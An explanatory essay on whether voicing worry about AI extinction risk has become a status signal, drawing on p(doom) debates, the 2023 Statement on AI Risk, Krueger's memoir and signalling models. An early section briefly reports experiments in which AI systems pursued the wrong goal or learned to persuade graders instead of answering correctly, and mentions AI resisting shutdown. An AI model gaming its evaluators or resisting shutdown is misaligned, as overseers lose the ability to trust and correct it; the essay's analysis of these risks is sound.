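# Public Concern about AI Risk: Whether It Is Losing Its Meaning, and the Case for Curiosity alongside Worry

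## What does it mean to say that concern about AI is losing its meaning?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence say publicly that it could destroy humanity. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about this danger, and the message has since spread well beyond them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

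Some people who work on AI risk think that, as concern has spread, saying one is worried has become a way to signal membership in a group, and listeners no longer learn much from it about how hard the speaker has thought. A related argument is that researchers may do better work on the dangers of AI when the subject fascinates them as well as frightens them. Others reject the premise, because in parts of the technology industry expressing worry openly now lowers a person's standing.

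### The risk and the people who work on it

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects. The definition goes back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Most writers on the subject would also count it as an existential catastrophe if everyone survived but AI systems permanently held all the power.

One route to such an outcome is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they write, the systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems somewhere that gives them the access and opportunity to do harm.

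Alignment research deals mostly with the propensity, and tries to get an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict how they will behave. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at persuading the people grading them but no better at answering correctly. Neither failure hurt anybody, but the worry is about similar failures in a system that can hide what it is doing or resist a shutdown.

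*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes safety research in the broader sense as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Capabilities research makes AI more powerful, and it gets far more money. The two overlap, since a model that understands instructions better is more useful and in some respects safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore proposes that safety work should improve safety by more than it improves general capabilities, and that researchers should check their methods against ordinary capability scores, such as accuracy at recognising images. *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to using the language of safety to make work look safer than it is, reports a similar check on safety benchmarks, the standardised tests that are supposed to measure how safe a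 model is. Across dozens of models, many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a team could raise its safety score simply by building a more capable model. A researcher's job title therefore does not show which kind of work they mostly do.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and advocates who work on severe risks from advanced AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces it to several overlapping groups, including people interested in existential risk, effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Members meet through web forums and career advice, and produce forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined but typical recruit, a computer science student who joins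 a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. Like this recruit, many of the people who voice concern about AI also build it.

The AI safety community is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, 600 of them technical and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from roughly 400 in 2022. The figures are based on team pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of intuition. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to earlier years had all been upward, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The organisations counted are also very mixed, and include both the European AI Office and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

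People also disagree about who belongs to the field of AI safety. The simplest rule would include anyone whose research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that rule appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. For example, it would include much of AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, and people often portray them as the safety community's opponents.

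### Signals, status markers and p(doom)

A signal is an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see, such as a belief or a commitment. In a town where nearly everybody uses plastic bags, carrying a cloth one suggests that a shopper cares about waste. If the neighbours admire such concern, the bag is also a status marker, which is a signal that raises or lowers a person's standing in a group. Once the supermarket starts giving cloth bags away and everybody has one, the bag reveals almost nothing about who cares about waste, though it still carries groceries just as well.

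An expression of concern about AI can work in the same way. By this I mean any public statement that AI may be catastrophically dangerous, such as a signature, an interview, a probability estimate or a company disclosure. People can't directly see how carefully a colleague has weighed the arguments, so they go by what they can observe.

Such cues may count for more in AI safety than in most sciences. In older disciplines, degrees and journals help people judge whose work to take seriously. Researchers worried about existential risk did much of their thinking outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, and lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes close-knit networks that share a jargon and rely heavily on trust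 and reputation. People in such networks have a motive to watch their words, so declarations of worry could plausibly serve as status markers, though this does not show that they do.

The best-known cue is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The shorthand goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum popular in the community, and reached the newspapers in 2023. Stated values cover almost the whole range. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put his above 95 per cent.

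Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), points out that the number may refer to the next ten years or the next two hundred. It may also assume that somebody first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) or superintelligence, which goes far beyond that. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, could honestly report 40 per cent, or multiply the two and report 20. Estimates also differ in whose judgement they include. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that his estimate fell to 10 to 20 per cent once he took other people's views into account.

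A reader replying to King gave an example of how badly people can misunderstand each other's estimates of doom. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take power away from humanity, and neither particularly expects it to kill everyone. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90 per cent because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5 per cent because he counts only the killing of everyone. Alice then wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

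King also complains that people in the community have begun to use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong, and that the term has become a "shibboleth". Another reader objected that the term hardly matters, because believing that AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger shibboleth than any abbreviation. If that is right, the belief would still mark who belongs even if people stopped using the term.

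### Three separate claims

The complaint that concern about AI is losing its meaning usually bundles three claims together. For convenience they can have names.

The *standing claim* holds that voicing worry about AI has become a way to gain standing. It has to be made about a specific group, because the same words can raise a person's standing in one circle and lower it in another. King reports both effects: insiders trade high estimates of the risk with each other, and opponents use "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely, to dismiss the whole group. King also calls the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. A proper test would compare people of similar ability and record who do and don't voice worry, and see who gets the jobs, grants and invitations.

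The *dilution claim* holds that the spread of statements of concern about AI has watered down serious engagement with the problem. It combines two ideas, and one can be true without the other. The first, dilution in the strict sense, is that a statement of concern reveals less about its speaker as more people make it for other reasons. The second, which goes further, is that people now think less hard because declaring concern has become enough.

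Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 20 have studied the arguments about AI risk. At first, 15 of those 20 voice concern, along with 5 of the other 80, so three in four of the people voicing concern have studied the arguments. A few years later, the same 15 voice concern, but so do 45 of the others. The share is now one in four, barely higher than the one in five among all employees. Voicing concern has lost most of its value as a sign that someone has studied the arguments, even though the same number of people have studied them. If joining in had led ten of the newcomers to do the reading, more employees would have studied the arguments than at the start, but voicing concern would still be a weaker sign of it than it was then.

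To find out whether dilution has happened, researchers would need to test what people who voice concern know and do, compare them with people who keep quiet, and repeat the comparison over time. A single survey that found shallow knowledge among the worried would not be enough, because the knowledge of worried people may have been just as shallow ten years earlier.

The *curiosity claim* holds that researchers should bring fascination to the work as well as worry. The reasoning is that people figure things out more easily when a problem fascinates them and they enjoy working on it, and that a culture of dread drives off capable newcomers. Evidence for the claim would have to link researchers' motives to the quality of their research. That is hard to get, partly because causation may run the other way, since people tend to enjoy what they are already good at.

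Each claim could be true without the others. In a laboratory where colleagues admire worried people only if they can defend their worry under questioning, voicing concern would bring status without being diluted, because ambitious people would have to do the reading to earn it. If a firm required staff to put a line about catastrophic risk in every presentation, concern would be diluted without bringing anyone status, because the line would reveal nothing about the presenter and nobody would rise by complying. Curiosity might improve research even if every public warning were rare, brave and well informed. And even if every warning were a pose, curiosity might not help, because fear might be better at keeping people working on dull but important problems.

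People in this debate often use anecdotes to support the wrong claim. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* tells of a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Friends answered that he surely could not be more than 99 per cent certain, and should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 per cent. The essay presents this as a sign that the social world around AI risk makes it harder for people to change their minds, and it may be one. But nobody in the story gains or loses rank, and the friends' argument has some merit, as the essay concedes, so the story is weak evidence about status. It bears more on whether people adjust their priorities when their beliefs change.

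### The content of a warning and the evidence it gives about the speaker

"Losing its meaning" is a loose phrase for the claim that statements of concern about AI now reveal less about the people who make them. When someone says "AI could cause human extinction", it may have become harder to infer that they have studied the question, believe what they are saying, or would give something up for it. The sentence still means the same thing whether a Turing Award winner says it or a teenager repeats it from a video, and whether it is true depends on facts about AI. The ambiguity of p(doom) is a separate problem, because the content itself would be unclear even if every speaker were a sincere expert.

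Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI risk, so they treat the fact that informed people are worried as a reason to worry. For them, a warning that reveals less about its speaker is also weaker evidence about AI. This matters much less for people who can follow the arguments themselves.

None of the three claims establishes how large the risk is. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss of control implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. They attribute the disagreement to different views about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Who gains from sounding worried has no bearing on those questions. Proof that every warning of the past three years was insincere would remove one reason to think the danger is large, but it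 would not be a reason to think the danger is small. The same reasoning applies to declarations of calm, since in circles that want AI to advance as fast as possible, optimism can also be a way to show that one belongs.

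## When did voicing worry about AI help or hurt a person's standing?

For most of the 2010s, an AI researcher who talked about human extinction risked looking foolish to colleagues. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning, took that risk early. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal to study deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which today's AI systems are built on. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely out of worry about extinction. In his serialised memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger writes that he expected to find that the experts had good reasons to be calm, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it much. He found that they hadn't thought about it much, with a few alarming exceptions.

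Krueger said little at first, because he wasn't sure how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He explained that such a system would probably want to colonise the reachable universe and would have better uses for the matter in the Earth and its inhabitants, but this didn't improve their reaction.

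The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the media ran simplified versions of its argument. Krueger remembers that virtually every AI researcher found the coverage ignorant and irritating. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, said that people had read too much science fiction, and went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. Bengio then sent the interview to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, and after that the whole group knew Krueger's view. He says nearly everyone he talked to about the risk in those early years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

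These are Krueger's own memories, and he thinks events have proved him right. They are better evidence of ridicule than of lasting harm. When he was a master's student, one of the most eminent people in the field replied to him eleven times in a single thread rather than shunning him. He went on to a post at the University of Cambridge, and Bengio later came round to much of his view. Other researchers may have had the same worry and kept it to themselves, but we can't tell how many from a memoir by someone who spoke up.

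### The fear of looking panicky

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an explanation for this kind of silence in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

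Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Each person feels uneasy but hides it to avoid looking panicky, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without losing face because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent alarm for AI. However impressive the next system was, researchers would keep telling one another that things looked fine, and anyone who waited for others to accept their worry would wait until it was too late.

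Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different reading, as Katja Grace (2021) points out in a reply to Yudkowsky for the research group AI Impacts. They thought that a person surrounded by relaxed people may fail to see the smoke as dangerous. Someone who has concluded that the smoke is harmless isn't hiding fear to protect their reputation, and many AI researchers in 2013 may have been in that position. Krueger's labmates seemed surprised by his views, and even surprised that he had any, which suggests they weren't secretly afraid.

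Grace tentatively accepts that people hold back for fear of looking scared, but doubts that alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm ringing, a person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace thinks people usually escape danger through a slower process, in which evidence builds up, people discuss it, and a few brave ones speak up early despite the embarrassment, making it easier for the next person. If so, shame slows the spread of concern but doesn't stop it. She advises people to correct their own judgement for the pressure to seem calm, and to look for ways to ease that pressure on others.

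### Alignment became respectable before extinction did

Krueger's account of the following years looks more like Grace's slow process than an alarm. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with many of the abilities of later chatbots, but getting it to use them took specialised skill. Making a model do what its user wanted was now a practical and commercial problem, and alignment research took off. Before then, Krueger says, he met students at every AI conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

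Within a few years, most of the field accepted that alignment was a core technical problem, but said it was of course not an existential risk. Krueger thinks the usefulness of the methods won people over, and was surprised that so few were drawn by intellectual curiosity. He writes that the safety research that gained acceptance was a sanitised version, which people had to present to their colleagues without the talk of extinction.

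He noticed another change in 2021, which grew stronger in 2022. Professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had came to him with serious fears about human extinction. Some told him, in effect, that he had been right, and asked what they should do now. Others still only hinted at the subject to see how he would react.

Researchers could work on alignment without embarrassment some time before they could comfortably say why the work might matter most. It is harder to judge how much had changed by 2022, because Krueger probably met far more professors who had begun to worry about extinction than a typical researcher did. He had been arguing about it for nearly a decade, so they would naturally look for him.

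### The Statement on AI Risk

In the spring of 2023, it was still easy to laugh at fears about AI. When a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't keep a straight face. In *Facing ai extinction*, a New Scientist column, Krueger (2023) replied that the worry was unfortunately not crazy and asked why more experts weren't speaking up.

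Krueger also had the idea of asking experts to sign a single sentence, because more of them could agree on that than on a long letter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on 30 May. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short introduction gives two aims that echo the fire-alarm debate. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make that easier. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know that the others knew. Yudkowsky had argued that no advance in AI would create this common knowledge, and the organisers tried to do so by publishing the signatories' names.

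More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk by the day of its release, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three researchers who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun, did not sign. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the standard AI textbook's authors, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. It notes that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed.

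Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers. A 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers gives some independent support to this claim of pluralistic ignorance. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years at 5 per cent, and the mean was 14.4 per cent. Many researchers who had never said anything alarming in public evidently thought the risk was real. The survey can't show why they had kept quiet, though, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent may just have other things to talk about.

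The order of signing probably mattered too. According to Roose, the organisers first showed the sentence to a few famous experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees added their names. A junior engineer who signs below Hinton and the chief executive takes much less social risk than Krueger did over drinks in Montreal. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures but few from the leading companies, where employees would have had to endorse stopping their employers' main work. The new statement proposed no policies. Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

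Because the statement was so short, it was easy to sign but also easy to regret. Two days after it came out, one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, chiefly because robots act directly on the physical world. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

The tone around the subject did change. *AI #14*, a weekly round-up of AI news, noted with delight that when the question came up again at the White House, "no one laughed". Jean-Pierre said the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. Doubters also became more polite. *Existential Risk?*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI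 published a week later, rejected the fear, but its writer began by saying how much he respected some of the scientists who signed.

It is unclear how much of this the statement caused, because attitudes had already begun to shift. In *Why Worry?*, Asterisk's editors recall that when they began commissioning essays on AI risk in January 2023, they expected to have to persuade nearly everyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". Within months, the New Yorker and the Financial Times had run essays on the danger, Time had put it on the cover, and the editors' mothers were scared. The editors also noticed a backlash, and some critics dismissed the executives' warnings as a sales pitch.

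Signing did not necessarily raise anyone's standing. Hinton and Bengio were already among the most admired people in the field, and their support made the worry more respectable. The statement seems to have made it less risky for people with less prestige to voice concern, but it could have done so without making concern a way to get ahead.

### P(doom) at parties

As worry became easier to voice, people in San Francisco started making small talk about it. In December 2023 Roose described p(doom) in the New York Times as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley. At the dinners that Grace hosts for doomers and the curious, guests might open a conversation by asking for someone's p(doom) or "timelines", meaning how soon they expect AI to reach various milestones. Levin's opinion piece *The doom scale*, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, describes a party in a mansion shared by ten tech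 workers, most of them in AI. Soon after Levin joined a conversation there, somebody asked for a p(doom). Levin had worked at an AI startup for almost a year and had heard the question many times.

These stories show that in some circles people expect each other to have a number ready. A newcomer who has to ask what the question means reveals that they are new. The evidence that some answers impress people more than others is much weaker. Isaac King thinks that people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong, and he adds in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that worried people celebrate when someone in power uses the term. He also half remembers a tweet, which he couldn't find again, that joked about effective altruists shutting people out of the "cuddle pile" if their p(doom) was too low. The tweet suggests only that at least one person had noticed some pressure to be gloomy.

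The probability of doom a person gives can also decide which side other people put them on. *Varieties of Doom* says that its writer used to give a figure of 12 per cent in private conversations, with the caveat that "doom" was a muddle of several ideas. Then it somehow became accepted that anything over 10 per cent made a person a doomer, supposedly because such a high risk settles what to do about AI, which the writer disputes. Another member of the community had assumed that the word meant someone at 80 per cent or more, asked a few people at a party, and got several different definitions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly, which makes him a doomer by the 10 per cent threshold but not by the 80 per cent one.

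The person who asked around at the party had been writing a case against using the word "doomer" at all. On this view, the label turns a belief, which new evidence could change, into an identity. People think badly about questions that have become part of who they are, and they start to see those who disagree as a rival tribe. Most people who get the label didn't choose it, and it sounds like "OK boomer", a phrase used to dismiss older people. If the argument is right, changing one's mind may also mean leaving one's group, both for a researcher who becomes less worried and for an optimist who becomes more worried.

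### "Doomer" as an insult

Outside the AI safety community, people who voiced worry faced mockery from effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and think the worriers are delaying a wonderful future. On social media, accelerationists called them "decels" and "basically terrorists". The mockery gained force whenever progress seemed to slow, so a person's standing could depend partly on how the latest product launch had gone. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, accelerationists saw a new chance to change how people approached AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

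Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", goes to the parties and conferences of the people involved and has held hour-long conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. She asked the researchers, who included friends, acquaintances and strangers, how hopeful they were about AI and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Nobody else can check these off-the-record conversations, and people who agree to talk to a journalist for an hour may not be typical. But she has compared several social circles, unlike most people who write about the subject from inside one.

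In June 2026 Sun gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, many of them in AI safety. The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, had read on Sun's Substack that "doomer" was now the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. This was surprising, since the heads of AI companies talk about doom themselves. Sun said she had been thinking mostly of startups and the venture capitalists who fund them, who still make up most of the tech industry. She said the claim was less true at the AI companies, where plenty of so-called doomers work. Qureshi's written summary leaves out this qualification and applies the phrase to Silicon Valley as a whole, but Sun's narrower version is more reliable.

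Sun says "doomer" stings in Silicon Valley because most factions there believe that technological progress is good and has brought nearly all the prosperity people enjoy. To them, somebody who would slow it down because of a speculative disaster looks timid and passive, like a peasant who would have voted against the Industrial Revolution. In Washington, she says, the word works well as an insult because people including the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have taught many American conservatives to think of AI safety as another "woke" excuse for regulating technology.

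The contempt for doomers goes along with what Sun calls "vice signalling", which means showing off how little one cares about causing harm in order to look bold. Her examples are the startups Mechanize, which advertises that it will automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". In circles that admire this, caring about harm looks like weakness. Sun thinks this keeps impressionable young people out of safety work they would otherwise have gone into. Because AI companies are competing for a small number of talented people, she considers this effect on career choices the main way the culture affects the technology.

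That is plausible, but Sun's evidence is mostly about people motivated by money. She has watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for jobs at AI companies, and a friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort were finishing early to do the same. She says they fear that AI will make human work nearly worthless and that anyone without a stake in an AI company will end up in a "permanent underclass". They might make the same choice even if all their friends admired doomers. The number of people working on AI safety also nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, by McAleese's rough estimate. It might have grown faster without the mockery, but somebody would have to ask young engineers what they had considered doing and why they decided against it to find out.

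Technical safety researchers seem to have some protection when they voice worry about AI. Sun says that they have money, colleagues and a professional network, and that Hinton and other pioneers of the field have made their work respectable among technical people. Their employers also need the work, because badly behaved models are hard to sell. A researcher can put up with some teasing from Andreessen if their colleagues admire the work. Voicing concern can even help a person's standing. Sun suspects that some executives who care little about safety pretend to care because the researchers they want to hire care about it.

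Krueger noticed the same division around 2020. People respect those who make AI systems behave, but are less comfortable with those who say the systems may kill everyone. A safety researcher at an AI company can spend all day making systems behave without having to mention that risk.

Sun is more concerned about journalists, academics and policy researchers who take the risk seriously. They earn less and have fewer allies. She says people in newsrooms make fun of anyone who seems to believe in existential risk, because they think that person has fallen for the AI companies' hype. Senior media figures have told her that fellows of the Tarbell programme, which supports journalists covering AI, are shills for Anthropic or some eccentric billionaire. The startup founders have nearly the opposite complaint, that the same people are enemies of the industry.

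Attitudes can also change fast. When Sun visited Washington in early February 2026, people told her that policymakers probably saw AI as little more than a "stochastic parrot", a machine that repeats patterns in text without understanding them. When she returned in late March, some of the same people said that voters were worried and politicians had better take the subject seriously. She credits new products, especially Anthropic's Mythos model and its Claude Code programming tool, and expects candidates for the 2028 presidential election to compete over plans for AI. But much of the voters' worry is about jobs, children and the power of big companies, so a senator can gain votes by attacking AI companies and still think that talk of extinction is silly.

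### The warnings of September 2026

Former Anthropic researchers were among those who issued another wave of warnings in September 2026. That month Evan Hubinger, who led alignment work at the company, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. CNBC asked other experts for their views on it. When Krueger had said something similar to a table of deep learning students thirteen years earlier, they had thought he was nuts.

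By then it was clearly possible to hold a senior position in AI and say such things. Amodei had given his 25 per cent a year before, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a range of roughly 5 to 50 per cent. But people at that level can be frank at little risk, so their example doesn't show what would happen to a new engineer who said the same in a team meeting. The former employees are also hard to interpret. Some people may leave because they feel unable to speak freely inside, as Hinton did when he left Google. And the most worried people may be the most likely to leave, and to talk about their worries afterwards, whether or not anyone would have minded had they stayed.

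A former Anthropic researcher who says that AI may kill everyone would find a sympathetic audience at one of Grace's dinners. Startup founders at a party could see the same person as an enemy of progress, and journalists in a newsroom could see them as a mouthpiece for the AI industry. So the claim that voicing worry raises a person's standing is plausible for parts of the AI safety community and some teams at AI companies, but looks wrong for much of the rest of the tech industry. The evidence for all of this is thin. It is mainly one researcher's memories, some stories about parties and one journalist's private interviews, and none of it compares careers, as a proper test would.

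## How can a sincere warning stop carrying information?

When voicing worry about AI wins respect in a group, or at least no longer invites ridicule, people who have thought little about the subject have more reason to join in. Listeners then find it harder to tell them apart from people who have studied AI risk for years. Economists worked out this logic decades ago in models of job applicants and of advisers with their own interests.

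### Signals that cost something

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can judge how productive applicants will be before hiring them. Many employers look at education. Spence argued that education can only work as a sign of ability if less able people have to spend more money or time on it, or find it more unpleasant. Otherwise everyone would find it equally worthwhile and get the same amount, so employers couldn't use it to tell applicants apart.

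The paper's main example has two kinds of worker. The less able are worth 1 to an employer and the more able are worth 2, regardless of education. An amount *y* of education costs a less able person *y* and a more able person only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a less able person would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, so only the more able, who spend 0.75, choose to reach it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Employers then find that their educated recruits are more able, so they keep paying more for education.

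If education becomes half as expensive for everybody, a less able person pays 0.75 to reach the old threshold of 1.5 and gain 1, and so enrols too. Education no longer separates the groups, although nobody has cheated. Employers could restore the difference by raising the threshold to somewhere between 2 and 4. Similarly, once a moderate warning is easy to give, people who want to stand out as serious may have a reason to give a more extreme one.

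When David Krueger told his labmates in Montreal that a superhuman AI would eat the earth, he drew some mockery. A student who only half believed it would have had little reason to put up with that, so the labmates could infer that he meant it. They could infer much less about whether he understood the question, because a stubborn crank can bear mockery at least as easily as a careful thinker. Spence makes the same point about jobs. How hard a signal is to send may depend on one kind of ability and not on another, so the signal can be useful to one employer but not another.

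The social risk of voicing worry also depends on who is listening. "Doomer" is a low-status label among startup founders, so a founder who voices worry to other founders gives better evidence of conviction than a guest who says the same thing at a dinner for worried people.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in the standard models, the listener can't verify the information and the speaker can lie without any direct penalty. Such talk can still be useful. If a friend calls to say that the bridge is closed, you take another road, because your friend gains nothing by misleading you.

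Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker needs to know. When the two want somewhat different things, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better the more similar their preferences are. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the adviser can reveal everything if the two want the same thing, but if one's gain is always the other's loss, the adviser might as well send messages unrelated to the truth.

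Even a well-meaning adviser's warnings can stop carrying information. Suppose an adviser knows how serious an AI risk is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a minister initially considers every level equally likely. The minister wants to set the level of caution equal to the risk, but the adviser wants it 10 points higher. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and soon the figures would be useless.

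The adviser can still credibly use two words, "low" for risks under 30 and "high" for the rest. The minister responds by setting caution at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the risk is exactly 30, the adviser wants caution at 40, halfway between 15 and 65. When the risk is smaller, 15 is closer to what the adviser wants, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. But if the adviser wanted caution set 25 points higher than the minister did, the lower range would shrink to nothing. The adviser would always say "high", and the minister would learn nothing. The adviser's only motive is wanting more caution than the minister does, not money or fame.

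People who speak purely for admiration are a harder case, because they want it whether or not they have studied the arguments. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cover speakers like this, whose preferences don't depend on the facts. Every message they send must benefit them equally, since otherwise they would always send the most rewarding one. If a gloomy statement earns more admiration than a hopeful one, they will all make gloomy statements, and listeners can't learn anything from them. Most people presumably want both to be admired and to be right, so what they say about AI is somewhere between a friend's call about the bridge and pure posing.

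### One hundred researchers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from a statement. Suppose the listener wants to know whether a speaker has engaged seriously with the arguments about AI risk. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance that an engaged person makes it ÷ chance that anyone else makes it)

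The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, engaged people and everyone else are equally likely to make the statement, so the listener learns nothing about whether the speaker is engaged. The further it is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the speaker is engaged.

Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are seriously engaged, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is engaged are 1 to 4. At first, speaking out is awkward, and 60 per cent of the engaged researchers do it but only 2 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60/2 = 30. Multiplying the odds by 30 gives 7.5 to 1, so a researcher who speaks out has an 88 per cent chance of being engaged. Later, speaking out becomes normal, and 95 per cent of the engaged researchers and 60 per cent of the others do it. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the chance that a researcher who speaks out is engaged falls to 28 per cent.

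| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged researchers who speak out | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Other researchers who speak out (on average) | 1.6 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Likelihood ratio of speaking out | 30 | 1.6 |
| Probability that a speaker is engaged | 88 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Probability that a silent researcher is engaged | 9 per cent | 3 per cent |

A listener might guess that everyone who spoke out was engaged and everyone else was not. At first, this guess would be correct for 90 of the 100 researchers, but later for only 51. By then, the listener would do better to ignore what people said and guess that nobody was engaged, which would be correct for 80.

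The fall comes entirely from the other 80 researchers. If only 2 per cent of them had still spoken out while the engaged group's rate rose to 95 per cent, the probability that a speaker was engaged would have risen to 92 per cent. So whether warnings lose information as they become more common depends on who the new speakers are. The Statement on AI Risk made it easier to voice concern, and could have brought in both experts who had kept quiet and people who had barely looked into the question.

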